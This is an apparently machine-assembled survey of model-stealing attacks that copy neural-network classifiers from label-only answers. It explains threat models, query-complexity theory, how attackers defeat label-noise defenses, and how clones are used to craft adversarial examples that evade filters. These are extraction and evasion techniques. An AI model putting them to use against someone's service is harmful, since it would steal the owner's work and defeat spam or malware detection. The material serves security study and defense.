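# Copying classifiers from their labels alone: hard-label and data-free model stealing

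## What does a classifier that returns only labels reveal?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into "cat" or "truck". Many classifiers are neural networks, whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. Companies often keep the weights on their own servers and sell access instead. A customer sends an input, pays a small fee and gets an answer back. Model stealing, or model extraction, means sending such a service enough inputs to train a second classifier that behaves like the first. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) lists more than a dozen names for the two models. Here, the model under attack is the victim, the copy is the clone, and one input together with its answer is a query.

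### From scores to a label

For each input, a network with K classes computes K raw scores, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

A hypothetical victim with four classes receives a photograph of a husky. Its logits of 4.0 for husky, 3.2 for wolf, 0.5 for cat and −2.0 for truck give probabilities of 67.5%, 30.3%, 2.0% and 0.2%. A soft-label service returns all four probabilities, while a hard-label service returns only "husky", the most probable class (the top-1 label). The hard-label service would return the same label for a photograph to which the victim gave a 99.9% probability of husky. An attacker who sees only the label therefore misses the 30.3% for wolf, which hints that the photograph lies close to the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the label changes.

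*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) explains why the probabilities missing from a label-only answer matter. A network may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that is still many times the probability it gives to a carrot. Such ratios contain much of what the network has learned about which things resemble each other. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) also distinguishes two intermediate kinds of service, those that return the top label with its score and those that return scores for the few most likely classes.

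A hard label from a classifier with K classes carries at most $\log_2 K$ bits of information, which is 2 bits for four classes, 3.3 for ten, and just under 10 for a thousand. It carries that much only if all K labels were equally likely beforehand. If the attacker can already predict one of ten labels with 90% confidence, and the other nine are equally likely, the answer provides about 0.8 bits on average. Random queries therefore become less useful as the clone improves, which is why so much work on label-only attacks concerns the choice of inputs.

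Some facts about the victim stay hidden however many labels the attacker collects. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) point out in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* that multiplying all the logits by the same positive number changes no label. Doubling them in the husky example raises the top probability from 67.5% to 83.1%, but the label is still "husky". Labels can therefore reveal where the decision boundary runs, but not how confident the victim is on either side of it.

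It is less clear how many services return only labels. *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing* (2024) describes commercial providers as returning only top-1 labels, and *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu, 2022) says that most do. But Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues found in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned precise confidence values. They treated returning only labels as the obvious countermeasure that an owner might adopt after learning of the attack.

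### The attack loop

Most label-only attacks on neural networks repeat the same few steps:

1. Collect or construct a starting set of inputs.
2. Send them to the victim and record the label of each.
3. Train the clone on the resulting pairs of input and label.
4. Pick or synthesize new inputs, usually with the clone's help, and go back to step 2 until the query budget, the largest number of queries the attack may use, runs out.

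*Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) compares four attacks of this form that differ only in how they synthesize the new inputs.

Step 3 is ordinary supervised training, with the victim in the place of a human annotator. The usual loss function, which training tries to make small, is cross-entropy. If $y_k$ is the victim's answer for class k and $c_k(x)$ is the clone's probability for that class, the loss on input x is

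$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_k \log c_k(x)$$

Under hard labels, $y_k$ is 1 for the class the victim returned and 0 for every other class, so the sum reduces to one term, minus the logarithm of the clone's probability for the returned class. Suppose that, for the husky photograph, one candidate clone gives husky 50%, wolf 45%, cat 4% and truck 1%, while another gives husky 50%, wolf 10%, cat 30% and truck 10%. The hard-label loss is 0.69 for both (in natural logarithms), so this query can't distinguish them. Against the victim's soft label, the losses are 0.78 and 1.19, which shows that the first clone matches the victim better. A label-only attacker has to recover that distinction from other queries, for instance on photographs that the victim labels "wolf".

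The loop comes from knowledge distillation, which compresses a model by training a small "student" network to reproduce the output probabilities of a large "teacher". In distillation, the same person normally owns both networks and has the training data, whereas a thief has only the answers to queries.

### Why copy a classifier?

Tramèr and colleagues named three motives, the simplest being to stop paying for predictions. In 2016, Google charged at least 50 US cents per 1,000 queries. The researchers set up their own decision tree, a classifier that works through a chain of simple tests, as a target on BigML and copied it with 1,150 queries. Anyone who expected to need more predictions than that had a financial reason to steal it. The attack relied on confidence values, and an attacker with only labels would have to pay for more queries.

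Another motive for copying a classifier, such as a spam filter or malware detector, is to evade it. An attacker with a clone can read its weights and use them to compute adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that the model's label changes, and then try them on the victim. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) did this using only labels in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. A network hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples they had made against their clone.

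The remaining motive is to learn about the training data, above all through membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular person's record was in the training set. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, still list recovering training data among the uses of a stolen model. For label-only attacks, the argument for this motive seems weaker than for the other two. Tramèr and colleagues showed a direct leak, but *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) notes that it depended on one type of model, kernel logistic regression, which keeps some training records among its parameters. Jagielski and colleagues add that membership inference benefits from a clone that closely matches the victim's confidence, which hard labels do not determine.

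### Accuracy, fidelity and transferability

A thief who wants free predictions needs a clone that is right. An attacker preparing adversarial examples needs one that resembles the victim, mistakes included. The literature accordingly scores clones in three ways, which Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, set out side by side. Write $v(x)$ for the victim's label, $c(x)$ for the clone's label and $y$ for the true class, and let $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equal 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. On N test inputs,

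$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[c(x_i) = y_i], \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[c(x_i) = v(x_i)]$$

For transferability the attacker takes M adversarial examples $x'_j$, each a slight alteration of an input $x_j$ that changes the clone's label, and counts how many also change the victim's:

$$\text{transferability} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}[v(x'_j) \neq v(x_j)]$$

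This number depends heavily on how large an alteration the attacker allows, since bigger changes fool more models.

Accuracy and fidelity can come apart, as in this invented test on ten images:

| Images | True class | Victim | Clone | Same label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | cat | cat | cat | yes |
| 5–7 | dog | dog | dog | yes |
| 8 | dog | dog | cat | no |
| 9 | cat | dog | cat | no |
| 10 | dog | cat | dog | no |

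The clone is right on nine of the ten images, so its accuracy is 90%, higher than the victim's 80%. Its fidelity is only 70%, because it agrees with the victim on seven images. A clone that repeated the victim's two errors and made no others would have 100% fidelity but only 80% accuracy.

The victim's accuracy $a_v$ and the clone's accuracy $a_c$ limit how high or low fidelity can be. Both models are right on at least a share $a_v + a_c - 1$ of the inputs, and exactly one is right on at least a share $|a_v - a_c|$, so fidelity must lie between $a_v + a_c - 1$ and $1 - |a_v - a_c|$. With accuracies of 80% and 90%, fidelity can be anywhere from 70% to 90%, and the example is at the bottom of that range. When the victim is very accurate, the range is narrower, and the clone's accuracy and fidelity tend to move together. In one attack by Jagielski and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a standard set of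 small photographs in ten classes, the victim's accuracy was 95.75%, and the clone reached 93.29% accuracy and 93.99% fidelity.

### Three goals of increasing difficulty

Jagielski and colleagues sort attacks by their goal. Task accuracy is the easiest, because the clone need not reproduce the victim's mistakes. Fidelity requires the clone to agree with the victim on inputs drawn from a chosen distribution, usually the kind of data the victim was built for. Functional equivalence requires agreement on every possible input, including inputs unlike any real data. Queries cannot establish more than functional equivalence, since networks with different weights can give identical answers on every input. Jagielski and colleagues also construct networks for which the number of queries needed to achieve it grows exponentially with the network's width, even when the service returns logits.

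A clone trained on the victim's answers tends to stall short of full fidelity because training involves chance, in the starting weights and in the order of the data. Jagielski and colleagues measured the effect on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They gave the attacker the same random choices that had produced the victim, leaving only irregularities in the graphics processor's arithmetic. The clone still agreed with the victim on only 93.7% of test images, 73.6% of adversarial examples and 65.7% of uniformly random inputs. A fidelity score therefore means little without the set of inputs used to measure it, and the score on ordinary test images overstates agreement on other kinds of input.

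Attacks that aim at functional equivalence solve for the weights directly instead of training a copy. Ito and colleagues have done this from hard labels alone, for networks with 4 or 6 hidden layers of 16 neurons each, trained on small images of digits and clothing. Their copies matched the victim's label on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs. These networks are tiny, and the attack makes generous assumptions. The attacker must know the victim's exact architecture and be able to send any numbers as input, and the victim must compute at high precision.

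### What the attacker starts with

Claims about an attack depend on its threat model, the list of what the attacker knows and can do. The attacker's data usually matters most, and Oliynyk and colleagues (2025) distinguish four cases. If the victim model classifies German traffic signs, the attacker may have original data, from the same distribution as the victim's training set; data from the same problem domain, such as traffic signs photographed in another country; unrelated data, such as pictures of animals; or no real data. Real data from another source, used in place of the victim's own, is also called proxy data.

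The clone's accuracy can depend heavily on the choice of proxy data. In *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020), the victim was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.5% accuracy. Queries from CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with different classes, produced a clone with 93.5% accuracy. Queries from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, produced at best 66.6% across all the training settings tried. An attacker who cannot find images resembling the victim's training data therefore has good reason to want to synthesize them.

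The threat model also includes the query budget, which is the maximum number of queries the attack can make. In the 47 papers on image classifiers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed, budgets range from under 10,000 queries to over a million. The clone may stop improving well before the attack uses its full budget.

An attacker who also knows the victim's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers) can give the clone the same one. This seems to be a minor advantage for attacks that train a clone, since Papernot and colleagues found that the clone's layers had relatively little influence on how well their adversarial examples worked. But an attacker who wants to recover the victim's weights, as Ito and colleagues do, needs to know the architecture.

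### Two senses of "data-free"

Attackers without suitable images can use a generator, a network that turns random numbers into synthetic inputs. Papers commonly call such attacks data-free, a term with two meanings. Strictly, it means the attack uses no real data at any stage. It is also used more loosely when the clone trains only on synthetic inputs, even though the generator may have learned from real ones.

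Sanyal and colleagues use the term "data-free" loosely. To copy a CIFAR-10 classifier, they trained the generator using photographs from 10 or 40 CIFAR-100 classes that do not overlap with the victim's. They also tested computer-drawn shapes on plain backgrounds in place of the photographs. Beetham, Kardan and colleagues (2023), in *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing*, object that even the shapes violate the truly data-free setting. That is strict, since anyone can draw random shapes, but the objection is stronger for the photographs. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that an attacker who needs unrelated photographs to train a generator assumes just as much as one who sends those photographs straight to the victim. They still classify both versions as data-free, partly because attacks that avoid real images often use a generator that someone else trained on real images.

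### From confidence values to labels alone

Work on copying classifiers goes back at least to 2005, when Lowd and Meek showed how to recover a linear classifier, one that separates two classes with a flat boundary, from labels alone. Most of the literature dates from 2016 or later. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues' main attacks treated each confidence value as an equation in the model's parameters. A logistic regression on d features has d + 1 unknown parameters, so d + 1 queries are enough to solve for them. They also tried attacks using only labels, a setting that learning theorists had long studied under the name of membership queries, in which the learner chooses inputs and asks for their labels. These attacks still matched victims on over 99% of inputs for several types of model, but needed up to 100 times as many queries. The same year, Papernot and colleagues applied label-only attacks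 to remotely hosted neural networks, starting from a small set of collected images. Generator attacks followed around 2020, and prominent early ones, including *Data-Free Model Extraction*, relied on the victim's probabilities and used about 20 million queries. A label-only method named ZSDB3KD needed 4,000 million queries, which Sanyal and colleagues reduced to about 8 million in 2022.

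## How many label queries does learning theory require?

The theory of membership queries applies directly to label-only copying. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, considered a learner who wants to identify an unknown set and can ask whether any given item belongs to it. The messages a spam filter labels as spam form such a set, so an attacker who sends the filter a message is making a membership query.

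The theorems use four quantities:

- The hypothesis class F is the set of classifiers that the victim might be, such as all linear classifiers with 64 features. The attacker knows F, but not which member of it the victim is.
- The error of a clone is 1 minus its fidelity. The attacker will accept an error of at most ε.
- The attack may fail to reach that error with a probability of at most δ, so its confidence is 1 − δ.
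- The query complexity q(ε, δ) of an algorithm is the number of queries that gets it to error ε with confidence 1 − δ, whichever member of F the victim happens to be.

The last clause makes q a worst-case number. One awkward member of F can raise it for the whole class.

### Bisection

Suppose that the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and that the victim answers "yes" to every number above a secret threshold t. The attacker first queries 0.5. The victim answers "yes" only if t is below 0.5, so either answer halves the interval that can contain t. The attacker then queries the midpoint of the remaining interval, and so on. After 10 queries the interval has length 1/1024, so a clone with its threshold anywhere in that interval disagrees with the victim on at most 1/1024 of inputs. In general, bisection needs $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ queries to guarantee that the clone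 and the victim disagree on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.

Random inputs require many more queries than bisection. Suppose the attacker gets labels for m random numbers and sets the clone's threshold at the smallest one labeled "yes". The error exceeds ε only if none of the numbers fell in the interval of length ε just above t, which has probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. Getting that probability below δ takes about $(1/\varepsilon)\ln(1/\delta)$ numbers, or roughly 4,700 for an error of 1/1024 with 99% confidence. Cutting the error by another factor of 1,000 takes 10 more queries with bisection, but 1,000 times as many with random sampling.

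### From a line to many features

A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the input's features and compares it with a threshold. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, reduced copying such a classifier to a series of bisections. Their attacker starts with one input of each class. For example, if a filter flags a message when $2x_1 + 0.5x_2 > 3$, the attacker might start out knowing that it flags (2, 2) and passes (0, 0).

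1. Change the features of the flagged input one at a time to match the other input until the label flips. Here (0, 2) already passes, so $x_1$ matters.
2. Bisect on $x_1$ to find the decision boundary, which runs through (1, 2).
3. Step back from the boundary by one unit of $x_1$, to (0, 2).
4. Increase $x_2$ until the label flips again, using bisection to find the exact point. It takes 4 units, so one unit of $x_1$ counts for as much as 4 units of $x_2$.

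The attacker now knows that the weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, and the boundary point gives the threshold on the same scale. With more features, the attacker repeats step 4 for each additional one, so a classifier with d features requires on the order of $d \log(1/\varepsilon)$ queries. An attacker using random labeled inputs would need on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ of them.

This works because the features are continuous. A feature that only records whether a word is present has no values between 0 and 1 to bisect. Lowd and Meek proved that, for classifiers with such features, deciding whether a given feature can ever change the label is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. But their spammer only needed to evade the filter, not copy its whole boundary, and they gave an efficient way to find a message that passes with at most twice the minimum number of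 changes.

### The counting bound

How far could a cleverer algorithm reduce these numbers? A counting argument sets a floor. Lecture notes from the University of Washington give it for two labels, and it extends easily to K. Draw the attack as a tree in which each query is a branching point with one branch per possible answer. A tree with Q levels of queries has at most $K^Q$ ends, and the attacker can name only one hypothesis at each end. To tell N hypotheses apart, the tree needs at least N ends, so

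$$K^Q \ge N, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad Q \ge \frac{\log N}{\log K}.$$

Locating a threshold in one of 1,024 equal intervals with yes-or-no answers therefore takes at least 10 queries, and bisection takes exactly 10. A network with a million 32-bit weights has at most $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ hypotheses, so with ten classes the bound is at most about 9.6 million queries. The true bound is lower because many weight settings produce the same labels.

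The counting bound can also be far too low. Angluin considered a class in which the victim answers "yes" to exactly one of the $2^n$ strings of n bits. Each "no" rules out only one string, so the attacker needs $2^n - 1$ queries in the worst case, while the counting bound is only n. For 20-bit strings, that is 1,048,575 queries compared with a bound of 20.

But this only applies to an attacker who wants an exact copy. A clone that always answers "no" disagrees with this victim on one string in a million, so if all strings are equally likely, it achieves nearly perfect fidelity with no queries. Angluin showed that even when some strings are much more likely than others, the number of random examples needed for an approximate copy grows only in proportion to n. Functional equivalence can therefore require exponentially more queries than high fidelity for the same victim.

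Some victims fall between these extremes, and the number of queries they require depends on where the attacker starts. Suppose the victim returns "yes" only inside an interval of length 1/1000 somewhere between 0 and 1. Finding a point in that interval can take about a thousand queries, but the attacker can then locate each end by bisection. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* therefore measures the number of queries needed for each specific target and input distribution, as well as for the desired accuracy. An attacker who already has one example of every class can skip the initial search, which takes most of the queries.

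### Copying as query synthesis

Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019) formalized this correspondence between learners and attackers in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*. In active learning, the learner chooses which inputs to have labeled. In its two main forms, the learner either selects from naturally occurring inputs or constructs any input at all, which is called query synthesis. They argued that query synthesis is the right model of theft because nothing restricts an attacker to realistic inputs and because it assumes no knowledge of the victim's data. A prediction service labels synthetic inputs like any others, even when a human labeler may see only noise in them.

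They define an ε-extraction attack as one that, for every victim in the class, produces a clone with error at most ε with a stated confidence. Their central observation is that any query-synthesis learner with complexity q(ε, δ) is also an ε-extraction attack with q(ε, δ) queries and confidence 1 − δ, because the attacker can run the learner and use the victim's labels as the answers to its queries.

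For linear classifiers, Chandrasekaran and colleagues used an existing algorithm that keeps track of the version space, the set of weight vectors consistent with all answers so far, and constructs each query to shrink it quickly. They measured error as the distance between the true and recovered weight vectors, both scaled to length 1. On a data set of handwritten digits with 64 features, the algorithm reduced this distance to 0.0001 in 900 queries, which cost 9 cents at Amazon's price at the time. The number of queries is close to the simple estimate for bisecting 64 weights, $64 \times \log_2 10{,}000 \approx 850$. If inputs pointed in every direction equally often, such a clone would disagree with the victim on about one input in 31,000. Real inputs are not distributed this evenly, and the researchers caution that the distance often has no direct relation to the error on real data.

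On a breast cancer data set, the same algorithm needed 400 queries, while Lowd and Meek's method needed more than 900 and left a much larger distance. The comparison is a little unfair because the older method was not designed to minimize that distance.

The results for curved boundaries are more mixed. The victims were kernel support vector machines, classifiers that can separate classes with a curved surface. At each step, the attacker generated random inputs and queried only the one about which the current clone was least certain. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that this took 5 to 224 times fewer queries than the method of Tramèr and colleagues, which uses several queries for each search for the boundary. On census data, it took 48 queries instead of 10,901, and the clone's accuracy rose from 97.0% to 98.2%. On the other three data sets, accuracy fell by 3 to 4 percentage points,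 so part of the reduction in queries came from accepting a less accurate clone.

Decision trees also have a theoretical guarantee, because a 1993 algorithm by Kushilevitz and Mansour needs a number of queries polynomial in n, m and 1/ε for trees with m nodes and n yes-or-no features. In their experiments, Chandrasekaran and colleagues instead used importance-weighted active learning. For each random input, this method compares the tree that best fits the answers so far with the best-fitting tree that gives the input a different label. The attacker queries the input if the two trees fit almost equally well. Otherwise, the attacker usually skips it, and gives extra weight to the few such inputs it does query. The earlier attack by Tramèr and colleagues relied on services that identified which leaf of the tree produced each answer.

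| Data set | Victim's accuracy | Clone's accuracy | Queries, labels only | Queries, with leaf identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census) | 81.2% | 80.2% | 244,188 | 18,323 |
| GSS happiness survey | 79.0% | 79.3% | 254,892 | 18,907 |
| Iris | 86.8% | 89.4% | 361 | 246 |
| Steak survey | 52.1% | 73.1% | 1,334 | 5,205 |

On the two largest jobs, doing without the leaf identifiers multiplied the number of queries by about 13. The steak survey took fewer queries, but its clone was 21 percentage points more accurate than the victim, so the two must disagree on at least 21% of the test inputs. The clone is therefore a poor copy of the victim, though it may be a useful classifier.

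Later theory specifies more precisely when decision trees can be learned from few labels. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) gives an algorithm that chooses which examples in an existing data set to label. The number of labels it needs grows only as a power of the logarithm of the data set's size, assuming that no path through the tree tests the same feature twice and that the data form a regular grid. Without those assumptions, the number becomes polynomial in the data set's size.

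It is fair to call extraction inevitable for linear classifiers with continuous features, since a service that answers truthfully can be copied for a few cents. For any other class, the result shows that an efficient attack exists if an efficient query-synthesis learner does, but it doesn't supply the learner. It also assumes that the attacker knows the victim's model class and that the service keeps answering. Chandrasekaran and colleagues concluded more narrowly that there is no "free lunch" for the defender, who might have to sacrifice accuracy to prevent copying.

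### When some of the answers are wrong

A service could try to spoil the copy by returning a wrong label now and then. Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved that occasional random errors only make the attack more expensive. Suppose that, for every input, the answer is wrong with probability at most φ, where φ is below 1/2. If a learner needs q queries when all answers are right, then

$$Q = \frac{8}{(1-2\varphi)^2}\; q \,\ln\frac{q}{\delta}$$

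queries are enough with wrong answers, at a confidence of 1 − 2δ. (*Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing* restates the theorem for data-free attacks.)

In the proof, the attacker runs the original learner but sends each input r times and keeps the most frequent label. By a Chernoff bound, which limits how far an average of independent trials is likely to fall from its expected value, the majority is wrong with probability at most $e^{-r(1-2\varphi)^2/8}$. Setting $r = \frac{8}{(1-2\varphi)^2}\ln\frac{q}{\delta}$ reduces this to δ/q for each input. The chance of any wrong majority over q inputs is then at most δ, and the learner's own failure probability adds another δ.

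Take a learner that needs q = 1,000 queries, with δ = 0.01, so that ln(q/δ) is about 11.5:

| Wrong answers (φ) | Repeats per input | Total queries |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 144 | about 144,000 |
| 40% | 2,303 | about 2.3 million |

The attack still works at φ = 0.4, where the service is wrong so often that few customers would pay for it. The figures are also loose upper bounds. Even at φ = 0, the formula gives 92,000 queries when 1,000 would be enough. Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper bound of the same kind, cuts the number of repeats to a quarter, giving 36,000 queries at φ = 0.1 and 576,000 at φ = 0.4.

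Algorithms designed for noisy labels do even better. With 40% of labels flipped at random, Chandrasekaran and colleagues used 36,546 queries to recover the 64-feature digit classifier to the same precision as before. That is about 40 times as many queries as without noise, whereas the theorem allows for more than 2,000 times as many.

The theorem's Chernoff bound applies only if the r answers to the same input are independent, so the service must draw fresh noise for each query. A service can easily avoid this by storing its answers or computing the noise from the input. The attacker then gets the same label r times, and the majority vote is no more accurate than a single answer. With φ = 0.1 and 1,000 inputs, about 100 of the labels would be wrong however often the attacker asked. Even one early mistake makes bisection fail. If t is 0.3 and the victim wrongly returns "no" for 0.5, the search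 moves to the upper half and ends near 0.5, with an error of about 0.2.

That breaks the proof, but the attacker may still succeed. If the service flips labels independently for each input, the attacker can replace r copies of one input with r slightly different inputs. On the line, the labels of 36 numbers close to 0.5 have independent errors, so their majority is as reliable as the majority of 36 fresh answers, unless t lies among the numbers. For linear classifiers, the attacker doesn't need to repeat queries. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe an algorithm that queries random inputs, multiplies each by its label (+1 or −1) and averages the results. The terms cancel out in every direction except that of the true weights. Randomly flipping a fixed share of the labels shortens the average but doesn't change its direction.

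To stop this too, the service would have to give the same wrong label to whole neighborhoods of inputs. It would then effectively be running a different, less accurate classifier. The attacker could copy that classifier, and honest customers would get its errors too. A service could instead randomize labels mainly near the boundary, where the probability of a wrong answer can reach 1/2 and the theorem no longer applies.

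### Where queries do not help

Choosing the inputs reduces the number of labels needed, but it doesn't make more classes of classifiers learnable. Kulkarni, Mitter and Tsitsiklis (1993), in *Active Learning Using Arbitrary Binary Valued Queries*, proved that even a learner who may ask any yes-or-no question needs the class to have a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which members of the class can assign labels in every possible combination. Real networks meet this condition because they have a fixed number of weights, each stored in a fixed number of bits, and so form a finite class.

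For a finite class of N hypotheses, even random inputs are enough in principle. A hypothesis whose error exceeds ε agrees with the victim on all m random inputs with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. So if m is at least $(\ln N + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$, then with confidence 1 − δ every hypothesis that fits all the answers has an error of at most ε. For the network with a million 32-bit weights, a fidelity of 95% would take at most about 440 million queries. However, the attacker still has to find a hypothesis that fits all the answers, and this argument doesn't bound the time that takes.

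Cryptography shows that learning a classifier from label queries can take too long. *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, by Angluin and Kharitonov, treats decrypting a one-bit message as a classifier that takes the encrypted message as input and outputs the bit as its label. Good encryption must stay secure even against an adversary who can have other messages decrypted on request, which amounts to making membership queries. Anyone who could learn this classifier from such queries in polynomial time could break the encryption. So if standard assumptions hold, such as that certain large numbers are hard to factor, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn any class of classifiers that can express decryption.

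One of those classes, constant-depth threshold circuits, is close to neural networks. These circuits have a fixed number of layers, and each unit outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. Kharitonov, in *Cryptographic Hardness of Distribution-specific Learning*, showed that they remain hard to learn when all inputs are equally likely, even if the learner only needs to do slightly better than guessing. These results concern computing time rather than the number of queries, so an attacker could collect enough labels to determine the victim and still have no practical way to turn them into a clone.

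Queries make some classes easier to learn. Finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time, can be learned in polynomial time with membership queries, while learning them from random examples alone is as hard as breaking certain codes. For Boolean formulas in disjunctive normal form (an "or" of several "and" conditions), Angluin and Kharitonov found evidence that queries don't help. Under a cryptographic assumption, if these formulas can be learned with queries, they can also be learned without them, at least when their size is suitably limited.

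A separate line of work tries to recover the exact weights of small ReLU networks, whose neurons output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative. Carlini and colleagues published a label-only attack in 2025 that they described as polynomial. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), Ito, Miura and Todo showed that neurons that almost never switch off can make the number of queries it needs grow exponentially with depth, and they proposed a way around this problem. The 2026 attack by Ito and colleagues needed about 5 billion queries for the tested networks with four hidden layers and about 106 billion for those with six.

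### Worst cases and trained networks

None of these hardness results shows that an ordinary image classifier is hard to copy. They concern attacks that must work on every classifier in a class, including ones built around a secret key. The networks that Jagielski and colleagues constructed so that copying them takes exponentially many queries are also special cases. There is no obvious reason to expect a network trained on photographs of animals to resemble either kind.

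The victim was itself trained on labeled examples with a feasible amount of computation, so functions of this kind can evidently be learned in practice. An attacker with similar inputs could label them by querying the victim, then train a copy in the same way. This argument is plausible but not a theorem, and it is weaker for an attacker who has no similar inputs.

The favorable bounds assume, however, that the victim belongs to the class from which the attacker picks the clone. Suppose that even the best clone in that class disagrees with the victim on a share ν of inputs. According to standard bounds that Chandrasekaran and colleagues quote, getting within ε of that clone's disagreement rate can take on the order of $d\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$ queries, where d is here the VC dimension. With ν at 5%, halving ε quadruples the number of queries, whereas in bisection it adds one.

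The theory doesn't yet give a usable value of q(ε, δ) for deep networks. The algorithms behind the linear results track which hypotheses remain possible after each answer. Chandrasekaran and colleagues considered that analysis very complicated for deep networks and left it to future work. The general bounds are too loose to use instead. The 440 million queries calculated above for a fairly small network are hundreds of times more than most published attacks on image classifiers use, so realistic query counts have to come from experiments.

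## How do attackers find and use the decision boundary?

Bisection is efficient because each query goes to the point where the attacker is least sure of the answer. Attacks on neural networks do the same by querying inputs close to the decision boundary. Some attackers do this to train a better clone, and others only want to change the victim's answer on particular images. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes the harm in each case. The owner loses a business advantage in the first, and the attacker finds adversarial examples that transfer to the victim in the second. The same methods serve both goals, so readers can easily mistake a good result on fooling a classifier for evidence about copying it.

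### What one boundary point is worth

A label is worth most when the attacker can't predict it, and near the boundary between "cat" and "dog" either answer is plausible.

Two nearby inputs with different labels are especially useful because the boundary must pass between them. A flat boundary satisfies $w \cdot x + b = 0$, so each point on it gives the attacker one equation in the unknown weights $w$ and threshold $b$. With d features, d such points are generally enough to solve for both, up to a common scale. A labeled point far from the boundary gives only an inequality, which many boundaries satisfy.

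With one feature, a single point can be the whole boundary. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 features (32 × 32 pixels with three color values each), so even a flat boundary takes 3,072 points to determine. A network's boundary also bends, so a point found near one photograph may reveal little about the boundary near another. With $d$ features, covering a surface with points a tenth of a unit apart takes on the order of $10^{d-1}$ points, which is 10 for two features and infeasible for 3,072. A useful clone doesn't need full coverage, because realistic photographs fill only a tiny part of that space. Even so, the attacker can't halve what remains to be learned with each query, as they can with one feature.

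### Steps computed on the clone

An attacker can compute the clone's derivatives without querying the victim. Papernot and colleagues used them in a method named Jacobian-based dataset augmentation. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of each of the clone's outputs with respect to each input feature. For an input x that the victim has labeled $v(x)$, the attacker takes the derivatives of the clone's output for that class, keeps only their signs, and moves every feature by a fixed step λ:

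$$S_{\rho+1} = S_\rho \cup \{\, x + \lambda\, \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x c_{v(x)}(x)\big) : x \in S_\rho \,\}$$

$S_\rho$ is the set of inputs after ρ rounds. With λ = 0.1 and pixels between 0 and 1, each pixel gets lighter or darker by a tenth of the range. The victim labels the new inputs, and the attacker retrains the clone from scratch. Each round doubles the set, so n starting images grow to $n \cdot 2^\rho$. A hundred images become 6,400 after six rounds and 102,400 after ten.

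A step with a positive λ raises the clone's output for the class that the victim returned, so it tends to lead deeper into that class rather than toward the boundary. Papernot and colleagues chose these directions because the clone's output varies along them. Reversing the sign of λ every few rounds raised the clone's fidelity after nine rounds from 78.01% to 89.28% on MNIST handwritten digits. The researchers suggested that reversal helps because repeated steps in one direction push pixels out of their permitted range. The reversed steps may also help because they move toward the boundary, but the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

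To stop the doubling, they also tried augmenting only κ randomly chosen inputs per round after the first σ rounds, which takes $n \cdot 2^\sigma + \kappa(\rho - \sigma)$ queries over ρ rounds. With n = 100, σ = 3 and κ = 400, ten rounds take 3,600 queries instead of 102,400. Combined with the alternating sign, this gave 82.90% fidelity after nine rounds, which was higher than the original rule achieved with a far larger set.

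These methods were meant to fool the victim, and a poor copy was good enough for that. The clone used to attack MetaMind's digit classifier had an accuracy of 81.20%, compared with the victim's 94.97%. A second clone, started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, reached 67.00%, yet 78.72% of its adversarial examples fooled the victim. On traffic signs, adversarial examples from a clone with 60.12% accuracy transferred at least as well as those from clones with 71.42%. High transferability is therefore weak evidence of a good copy, particularly since these attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3.

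### Adversarial examples as queries

An attacker can compute an input that just crosses the clone's boundary, rather than taking one fixed step, and query the victim with it. If the victim's label changes too, the two boundaries roughly agree there. If it doesn't, the clone's boundary is in the wrong place, and the new label helps correct it.

DeepFool, an algorithm for finding small adversarial changes, shows how to reach the clone's boundary. For a linear classifier with score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the nearest boundary point is

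$$x' = x - \frac{f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

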